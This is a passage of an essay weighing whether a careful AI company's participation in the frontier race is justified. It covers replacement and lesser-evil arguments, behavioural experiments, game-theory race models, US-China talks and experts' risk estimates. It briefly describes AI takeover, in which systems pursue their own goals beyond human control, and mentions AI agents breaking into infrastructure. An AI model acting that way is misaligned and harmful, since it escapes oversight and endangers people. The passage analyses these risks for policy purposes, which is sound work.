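MacAskill doesn't think this excuses careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or child trafficker. For other careers, he looks for conditions under which the harm isn't a decisive objection. One is that the job leaves none of its supposed victims worse off than they would otherwise have been. He compares this with a case by Bernard Williams, in which a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. Williams himself thought Jim should probably do it, but didn't think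 the choice was easy. The other condition is that the harm is an unintended side effect of a much greater good. MacAskill stresses "much" because few people would accept killing 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101.

His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazi war effort and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than anyone else in his place would have.

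A careful AI company could meet MacAskill's first condition very well. Catastrophe threatens everyone, so if the company lowers the total risk, the people it endangers are the same people it protects. But a frontier company can't copy Schindler, who did good partly by making munitions badly. It must build models about as capable as its rivals' to stay at the frontier, so the good it does has to come from its research, its safeguards or its influence on others.

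A bigger difference between Sophie and a founder is that the petrochemical company has a vacancy that one person will fill whether or not Sophie applies, while Anthropic's founders weren't filling an existing vacancy. Some of Anthropic's investors and engineers would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so its growth partly replaced theirs, but it also added a competitor. MacAskill's subtraction therefore fits a researcher considering a job at OpenAI much better than it fits a company's founders.

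Even for a job, comparing one person with one replacement is too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sophie's replacement would have come from a clinic where he saves six lives a week, and that the clinic would have replaced him with someone who saves five. If Sophie takes the charity job, the two posts together save sixteen lives a week, compared with fourteen if she doesn't. Her decision therefore saves two more lives a week, twice the original estimate. Todd still thinks such effects usually determine which career is ethically better, once one has followed the chain far enough.

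If a whole AI company closed, a very long chain of effects would follow, and "OpenAI would do it instead" describes only the first step. If Anthropic closed, some of its researchers would join OpenAI or Google and make those companies faster, and perhaps more careful. Others would start new companies or leave the field. Customers would move to competing models, and rivals would take over some, though perhaps not all, of the computing power that Anthropic has agreed to buy.

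### Doing it less badly

In October 2016, members of the British Parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would quickly fill the gap and would have far fewer scruples about humanitarian law. Falk and colleagues cite his reply as a refined version of the replacement argument, and they suspect that the side benefits it claims are often mere excuses.

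The first half of Johnson's reply is a no-difference claim, and the second half is a lesser-evil claim, meaning that taking part is better than leaving the work to someone worse. The two can't both be fully true, because a seller whose scruples reduce the suffering does make a difference. Frontier companies need the lesser-evil claim. If Anthropic made no difference, Amodei couldn't say that its presence makes AI safer. The lesser-evil claim is also harder to prove, since it requires evidence about how the company behaves, how its rivals would behave without it, and whether it could do more good by staying out.

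In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Samin asks what is good about Anthropic building a system that kills everyone slightly earlier than OpenAI would have done. Nothing is good about that outcome, but Anthropic's defenders reply that the comparison is between probabilities. Someone at Anthropic might think that catastrophe is half as likely if Anthropic gets to powerful AI first.

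Critics in the LessWrong exchange then argue that a lower probability of deaths doesn't excuse an action that might kill people. If several people are planning to murder Bob, that doesn't entitle anyone else to try to murder him by a method that is slightly less likely to work. The critics think "don't build a doomsday machine" is the same kind of rule as "don't murder", and that people should keep to such rules even when a calculation favours breaking them, because people are bad at predicting consequences. They also compare the companies to a general who calls war inevitable and so will never take responsibility for starting one.

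The defenders, some of whom disagree with much that Anthropic does, answer that nobody there is trying to kill anyone. They prefer the analogy of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal illness, adding a new risk but lowering the patient's overall chance of dying. They agree that a company would be highly reckless to continue if it were the only one that could cause the catastrophe, because it could then remove the risk by stopping, but no company is in that position. They add that one can want every country to give up nuclear weapons without wanting one country to disarm alone. The critics reply that a surgeon may not operate on someone who hasn't agreed to it, which raises the separate question of consent.

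Neither a murderer nor a surgeon is a good comparison for an AI company. A murderer intends to kill, which AI companies don't. A surgeon's operation treats the illness. In this case the illness is what the other companies are doing, and a careful company doesn't treat that just by building something similar.

Suppose two people each have an independent 30 percent chance of killing Bob, so that he has a 51 percent chance of dying. If a third person makes a separate attempt with a 15 percent chance of success, Bob's risk rises to about 58 percent, even though the newcomer is the least dangerous of the three. The newcomer helps Bob only by replacing one of the others or getting in their way. So the defenders seem right that a lesser evil can sometimes justify taking part in something dangerous, but the critics also seem right that being less dangerous than one's rivals isn't enough to justify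 it.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures that follow are invented, to show how the lesser-evil claim works and what could defeat it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if a careful company leads the field, and 30 percent if another company does. It would be a mistake to conclude that the careful company halves the risk by entering, because it may not end up in the lead. If entering gives it a 40 percent chance of leading, the total risk is:

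0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%

Entry has lowered the risk from 30 percent to 24 percent. If it also speeds up the race enough to add more than 6 percentage points of risk, it does net harm.

So far the risk of staying out has been 30 percent, which assumes that staying out has no effect on anyone else. Suppose instead that a company which refused to build, and said why, might bring about a pause under which the risk would be only 5 percent. If *p* is the chance of getting that pause, the risk of staying out is:

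5% × *p* + 30% × (1 − *p*) = 30% − 25% × *p*

This equals 24 percent when *p* is 0.24, so a 24 percent chance of the pause cancels the gain from entry. If entry also adds 3 points by speeding up the race, a 12 percent chance is enough.

People who know the industry disagree about how likely such a pause is. Some of Anthropic's critics think that a company closing a business worth billions because it feared human extinction would shock the public and the staff of the other companies. Its defenders expect the other companies to carry on, and think that lawmakers listen more to a company at the frontier. If so, entering might make a pause more likely. The calculation should use the difference between the chance of a pause if the company stays out and the chance if it enters.

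The example also assumes that only the leading company's conduct matters. That might be true if the first company to build superintelligence could prevent others from building a dangerous version, or if everyone copied its safeguards. But if each company's system could cause a catastrophe independently, the careful company would be in the same position as Bob's third attacker. With a 15 percent risk from its system and a 30 percent risk from a rival's, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 40.5 percent. Anyone who defends the careful company by comparing 15 percent with 30 percent should explain why its system would replace the dangerous one rather than exist beside it.

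### How people use the excuse in experiments

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think someone else would do the harm anyway. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had people choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, though participants learned this only afterwards. Of 124 people who decided alone, 45.9 percent took 10 euros and let the experimenters kill the mouse. In a second condition, a seller with a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of these sellers, 72.2 percent were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. In a market of nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 75.9 percent.

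Falk and Szech expected the larger market to do more damage, because a seller there could think another seller would make the deal anyway. But the difference between the two markets wasn't statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence about the replacement excuse in particular.

Falk and Szech's broader conclusion, that markets erode moral values, is also disputed. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) argues that their results support the opposite view. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that Falk and Szech had compared a single individual decision with ten rounds of trading. They ran a similar experiment with donations for leprosy surgery, using the same number of rounds for individual decisions and trading, and found that repetition, not the market, made people behave worse.

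The later experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech isolates the excuse better. In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0 percent took the 10 euros. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight without knowing what the others would choose. Each person who took the money received 10 euros, but all eight mice died if even one person took it. The share who took the money rose to 58.6 percent, and all the mice died in every group. People were more likely to take the money when they thought their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome.

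Falk and colleagues found the same pattern with donations to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent in groups. The group share rose another 12.5 points when people played a second time.

These groups were in Parfit's flat valley. Someone who thought that refusing the money wouldn't save the mice was almost certainly right, yet the group could have saved them by refusing together. Falk and colleagues estimate that the moral cost of killing eight mice was equivalent to about 71 euros for the average participant, and nobody received more than 10 euros for it. About 18 percent of those who were sure their choice couldn't matter still turned the money down.

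Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, using markets where each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When any one trader could supply the entire market, so that nobody could prevent a trade by refusing it, 83 percent of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. In two markets where individual traders had more power to prevent trade, only 16 percent and 32 percent did. Participants considered the trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so those in the first market hadn't traded more because they had persuaded themselves it was acceptable.

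That result makes it harder to rely on social disapproval as a remedy. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that people don't use the excuse that someone else would do it when a social norm classes the act as immoral, but are more inclined to use it when there is no norm. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) concludes only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. There is no settled norm against building frontier AI, so if Bartling and Özdemir are right, people will find the excuse easy to use for that work.

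The experiments show that people act on the excuse, but they don't show that it is unsound. They also don't test the lesser-evil claim, because no participant could kill a mouse in a less harmful way than someone else would.

### Who estimates the numbers

The lesser-evil argument usually goes wrong when the person who gains from entering the race also estimates the figures. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The quantities are so uncertain that a small adjustment to several of them can reverse the answer, as in this continuation of the invented example:

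| | Someone who gains from entry | A sceptical outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk if the careful company leads | 15% | 20% |
| Risk if another company leads | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the careful company leads | 40% | 30% |
| Risk added by a faster race | 2 points | 4 points |
| Chance that staying out brings a pause with 5% risk | 4% | 8% |
| Total risk if the company enters | 26% | 31% |
| Total risk if it stays out | 29% | 28% |

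None of the outsider's figures is extreme, and an honest insider would struggle to prove any of them wrong. Yet using them changes the estimated effect of entry from the insider's 3-point reduction in risk to a 3-point increase.

The experiments offer only limited support for the suspicion that people bend such estimates in their own favour. When Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved spectators to guess how likely a group member's choice was to matter, the spectators' guesses were close to the participants'. Both groups greatly overestimated it, whereas someone looking for an excuse to take the money would have underestimated it. But the participants had to estimate only one thing, and they could earn a little extra for accurate guesses about the others' choices. Company leaders have to estimate several things, with fortunes at stake, and may never find out whether they were right.

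Self-interest also affects some estimates more than others. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. That estimate reflects badly on his own industry, and it would be unfair to dismiss it as marketing. But a high total risk is compatible with Anthropic's case, and even makes a careful builder seem more necessary. There is more reason to be suspicious of a company's estimates of how much safer it is than its rivals and how much it speeds up the race.

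MacAskill considers a related danger, that people who enter a lucrative profession for good reasons will gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that they announce their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. A company could similarly publish its estimates of these quantities and let people with no stake in the company produce their own. Parfit's account of right action gives a reason to take the outsiders' estimates seriously. On his account, what someone ought to do depends on what they have reason to believe, and a sincere but unreasonable belief can't justify an act.

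Another test is to imagine a rival making the same argument. If three companies each believe they are half as dangerous as either of the others, at least two of them are wrong. Glover saw a similar problem with the no-difference argument, because people who believe it will use it to rationalise terrible things even if it is sometimes sound. He considered whether it might be better to keep the idea among the few who could use it properly. AI companies can't restrict the lesser-evil argument in this way because they have already published it, and careless developers can quote it too.

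## Testing the claim that the race cannot be stopped

Even if a company can't improve matters by quitting the race on its own, it might improve them by slowing down together with its rivals. So its leaders can justify continuing at full speed only if nobody can arrange a joint slowdown. According to the usual argument that nobody can, which comes from game theory, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can trust the other's promise to hold back. Whether this is true depends on what each side would actually gain or lose by racing, and on what each believes about the other.

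### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The paper focuses on states, chiefly the United States and China, and on national self-interest. It defines a state as racing if its AI policy aims mainly at getting AGI before anyone else. People who favour racing think that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They also think that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

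On those assumptions, the payoffs look like this. Higher is better, and only the order of the numbers matters:

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A should race either way, and since B is in the same position, both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

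But even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, changing the payoffs can stop it. With a penalty of 3 on any side that raced, racing alone would be worth 1 and racing together −1, so both sides would do better to hold back. The American government could impose this kind of penalty on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No authority could impose one on the United States and China, so they would have to agree on penalties and enforce them on each other. A leader who describes competition among American companies as a prisoner's dilemma has therefore given a good reason to regulate them rather than accept that the race can't be stopped.

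### Why a likely winner might still hold back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the numbers in this table are wrong, and they revise them in three steps.

They first lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for everyone, including the winner. Alignment would remove only one of the dangers they list. A small group could use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power, and a state that feared its rival was about to win could start a war to prevent it. AI could also make missiles and submarines easier to find, so nuclear powers would begin to doubt they could retaliate after a first strike.

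Racing also leaves less time to deal with any of this. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they know less about safety when models reach any given level of capability. And testing a model for dangerous abilities is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails the test.

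Their second change is to lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A one-generation lead may not be enough. A country might need AI at level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15, and the rivals could prevent that, for example by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level would keep out the best-resourced states. Recursive self-improvement could quickly open a large gap, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

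Finally, they raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, since countries that cooperate could also share safety research and agree on testing, with less risk of war. The table now looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 5 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

The result depends mostly on the last change. Before it, racing could never leave a state worse off, because the state would get 3 either way if its rival held back and would do better by racing if its rival raced. The result therefore requires cooperation to be valuable and achievable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that judging how likely cooperation is lies outside the scope of their paper, though they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War. Their argument is still a good reason to seek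 an agreement.

### When each side would hold back if it trusted the other

The revised table describes an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If each side trusts the other to hold back, it prefers to hold back too, because restraint then brings 5 and racing brings 3. They could still race out of fear of being the only one to hold back.

The amount of trust they need can be calculated, though the exact figures are only illustrative. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is then worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better if *p* is more than one third. In the original table, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*. Good evidence that a rival means to slow down can therefore end the race in an assurance game, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's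 dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, though they don't include this in their tables. It could push the payoff for racing together below 0, which would make holding back the best choice even against a rival that races. But this only follows if the second racer adds substantially to the danger. If one racer causes nearly all of it, a country that holds back faces almost the same risk and also loses the race.

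### A danger that doesn't deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses that possibility to argue for the opposite conclusion, claiming that making the danger larger doesn't slow the race at all.

Tan imagines two players, one of whom will deploy AGI first. With probability π the system is aligned, and the winner gets a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. Whoever goes first also pays *I* to build the system. If the winner takes everything, the average payoffs are:

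- Going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Going second: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. With invented figures of 80 percent for π, 100 for the prize and 10 for the cost of building, the comparison looks like this:

| | Catastrophe costs 1,000 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
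| --- | --- | --- |
| Going first | −130 | −330 |
| Going second | −200 | −400 |
| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |

Both players expect to lose by deploying the system, but each would rather deploy it than let the other do so. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region". It widens as *D* grows, because the expected result of deploying gets worse while the advantage of going first stays the same. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

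The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. A player can decide whether to be first but cannot bring about an outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan acknowledges this and treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way, not as a choice that anyone can deter. He contrasts his model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, both can settle on restraint if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of being first.

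The cancellation fails whenever one player's restraint lowers the total risk. Suppose that if one player holds back, there is some chance the other will too, in which case neither deploys and both get 0. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, holding back is better when that chance is above 35 percent. If the loss is 2,000, the chance only has to be above 17.5 percent. A larger danger therefore makes restraint worthwhile at a lower chance that the other player will join in, which is the reverse of Tan's result.

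Restraint can be the better choice even if the rival keeps building. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. If one player's restraint gives the other the confidence to take longer, and this raises the chance of alignment from 80 to 90 percent, the expected loss from going second falls from 200 to 100, which is less than the loss of 130 from going first.

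If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the catastrophe term in Tan's formula no longer cancels. The player then gains what Tan calls a saviour premium by going first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of alignment. If it puts its own chance at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, the premium is 100 when *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1,000, and 200 when *D* is 2,000. So the worse such a player expects a catastrophe to be, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan names Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who reason like this. By the same formula, a player with the more dangerous system should let the other go first, but few developers will think their own system is the more dangerous one.

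Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. He expects a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, to be ineffective too unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. He suggests making developers post a large sum that they lose if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. He also suggests sharing the prize, because nobody would gain by going first if the runner-up were sure of half.

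Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested this claim. The Hugging Face break-in, a fairly small warning shot, helped change what the companies' leaders said they wanted. But none of them made a binding commitment to slow down, so Tan could still be right about what they will do.

### How far behind China is

In most versions of the argument, the rival who won't stop is China. The best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead, but he infers this from the dominance of Anthropic and OpenAI and doesn't measure the gap.

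Anthropic is more confident about computing power. It says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

If that is right, it weakens the case for going at full speed. As Amodei argued in January, democracies could use a lead of that kind to build more carefully. China would then be a reason not to stop forever, but it wouldn't explain why American companies have to go as fast as they do now. Their speed would have more to do with competition with each other.

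If the gap between America and China is small, an American slowdown is riskier, but whoever wins by a few months is also less likely to dominate the loser. Some of China's progress may also depend on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that followers can catch up by stealing a leading model or by training their own models on its answers, and a slower leader would give them less to copy.

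China's intentions are harder to establish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence about its investment showed that it was racing to AGI. That evidence is now more than a year old. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, partly because China is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this reasoning. A government's repression at home is some evidence of how it would use more power, but it doesn't settle what the government would do to other countries or show that the government would refuse a deal that protected its own survival.

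### What Beijing and Washington have said

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation. But he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Beijing responded mostly to the restrictions. According to The Korea Times, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI, and an editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto misattributes that phrase to Xi Jinping. Both complaints were more about containing China than about the speed of AI, so they are poor evidence that Beijing would reject a slowdown offered on equal terms, and no evidence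 that it would accept one.

President Trump called attempts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that, before his summit with Xi later in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi himself said the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, which doesn't commit him to any particular speed.

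The summit still produced an agreement, in which the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of it. The White House and the Chinese State Council used almost the same words, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the State Council wrote "AI".

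The incident channel resembles a nuclear hotline, and the Hugging Face break-in shows why the two countries might need one. If American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, Washington would have to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says the channel's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who is at each end.

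In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The article adds that the United States will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

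None of these agreements limits how fast anyone builds AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in America's lead. There will probably be no treaty soon, but the two governments can cooperate on AI. They had begun to do so within two months of Trump's "SICK conspiracy" remark.

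### Checking an agreement and enforcing it

A country won't slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. Developers still seem to need very large clusters of chips to build frontier AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that inspectors could monitor these fairly easily. Better algorithms may make monitoring harder by letting developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Inspections can also expose secrets, and researchers are still working out how to design checks that confirm a promise is being kept while revealing little else.

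Enforcement is less developed than verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They also consider a scheme in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's project that gets too far ahead. This could gain time even if the states didn't trust one another, but if data centres became well protected against hackers, states might be left with only the threat of firing missiles at them. They don't decide whether states should try the scheme.

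Tan thinks the effect of monitoring would depend on how close the race is to its end. A leading country that can see its rival is years from finishing has time to be careful. Near the end, the same information could make countries rush, because one that sees it is about to lose may deploy whatever it has. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

The two countries don't have to become friends first, because verification is most useful when countries don't trust each other. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an agreement among democracies alone isn't enough for risks this large, and that decades of arms control offer experience in designing checks for periods of rivalry and low trust.

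Agreements between companies also face a legal obstacle. Amodei says that some of the coordination he wants among companies in democracies is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The obstacle is probably competition law, which generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit their output. But a government can remove it by making an exception or setting the limit itself. Competition law also doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own or telling lawmakers what limits it would accept.

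### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Some critics object that people who talk about a race help to create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, because the rival becomes afraid of being dominated. Racing also persuades the rival that mutual restraint isn't possible, even if it had been possible before.

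The assurance game shows how this could happen without anyone lying or acting irrationally. In the revised table, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side holds back is above one third. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 40 percent, so it should hold back. American leaders then sincerely announce that China will never slow down and so neither can they. Beijing lowers its estimate to 25 percent and starts to race. The Americans can then say that events have proved them right, even though their own announcement led Beijing to race.

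This objection has limits. Chinese companies want customers and would compete for them whatever Americans said about a race. A leader with good evidence that a rival is racing should also be able to say so, since pretending otherwise could leave a country unprepared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what. They think no rival's behaviour is that fixed.

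If Amodei or Altman says "the race can't be stopped," he is partly stating what he intends to do, not just making a forecast as a spectator would, because he is one of the people running in it. The usual mistake is to treat the claim as a fixed fact about other people when the speaker's own conduct affects whether it comes true.

A small example from September shows that one company can influence another. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do it too, as Alberto reports. Anyone who assumed that OpenAI's behaviour was fixed would have told Anthropic that going first was pointless. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so the example does not show that OpenAI would have matched a slowdown as readily.

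People who notice this influence can overestimate it. In the assurance game, a country that holds back alone gets the worst payoff, however good its intentions. A country can avoid most of that danger by making a conditional offer, in which it promises to slow down by a stated amount if the other side does too and explains how each could check. If the other side refuses, the first has lost very little and has learned something about its rival. Amodei came close to making such an offer to the other American companies. His proposal to China came with a request to keep the country short of chips, so Beijing's angry reply doesn't show how it would have answered an offer without that request.

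## Weighing the benefits against the chance of catastrophe

Slowing down together would also make people wait longer for whatever good AI can do. Whether that delay is justified depends on how many lives AI would save once it arrived, how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, and how much of that danger extra time would remove. Most public argument is about how likely catastrophe is, but the answer depends more on how much extra time would reduce the danger.

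### The benefits so far and the benefits promised

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases and bring much faster economic growth, abundance and a renaissance of democracy. He also has personal reasons for wanting medicine to advance quickly. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. His father's death illustrates the harm of delay, because whenever a cure comes a year late, some people die who would otherwise have lived.

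The clearest gains so far are in mathematics. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He said in November that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he also cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, of which AI did fewer than 2 percent acceptably a year earlier and about 40 percent by November.

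The cures Amodei describes are still a forecast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) doubts that even AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. AI's success in mathematics is some evidence that it will speed up medical research, but a computer can check a proof far faster than doctors can test a drug. Christiano finds the same success worrying because machine learning is a lot like mathematics, so AI might soon advance as suddenly at building AI.

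Slowing AI development would delay more capable models, but researchers and doctors could keep using the ones they have. The comparison should therefore count only the benefits that require more capable AI or that it would bring sooner.

### What the risk estimates measure

The risk figures that people quote for AI describe several different events:

| Who | When | Event | Time span | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
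| 2,778 AI researchers (average) | Reported January 2024 | Human extinction | None given | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel Prize winner | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | 1 in 3 |
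| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Misaligned AI stops people living normally | 1 year | Perhaps 20% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can | None given | About 50% |
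| Dario Amodei | Reported August 2026 | Extremely bad outcomes | None given | About 25% |

Hubinger gave his estimate after a colleague resigned in protest. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was speaking for himself and later said that the risk from today's models is low. When Hinton gave his estimate, he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Turner, whose figure appears in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, said that it depends on what people do next. Nanda, quoted in Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, finds a risk of that size absurdly high.

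Christiano's figures are mostly about control. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would have as little chance as one person fighting the US army. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano wrote in September that most people could die if humanity lost control of superintelligence. A takeover could therefore kill billions of people and still leave many alive.

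Christiano's two estimates for the coming year in the table, 4 percent and then 20 percent two months later, are not directly comparable because the second covers a much broader event. That November figure, from Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), includes outcomes in which his listeners are dead or enslaved, as well as ones in which they are only suffering from collateral damage. He had still become more worried over those two months, raising his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from a half to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data he based this on.

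The 50 percent chance of takeover given in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) assumes that people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano hopes they won't, but thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic government action. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he has also given a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This second estimate covers whether AI could overthrow the government, not whether it would.

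Almost everyone named in the table has warned publicly about AI, so their estimates are probably higher than those of AI researchers in general. The survey in IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI?* (2024) largely avoids this problem because it covered people who had published at six leading AI venues, but they answered before most of the progress that has alarmed the people in the table.

### What a year's delay costs

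About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent. Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that every living person counts equally. Delaying AI by a year would then lead to about 60 million more deaths, but each percentage point by which the delay lowered the chance of extinction would save 82 million lives on average. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

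Few people expect AI to end all deaths on arrival, and other assumptions can change too. Each row here changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that repays a year's delay |
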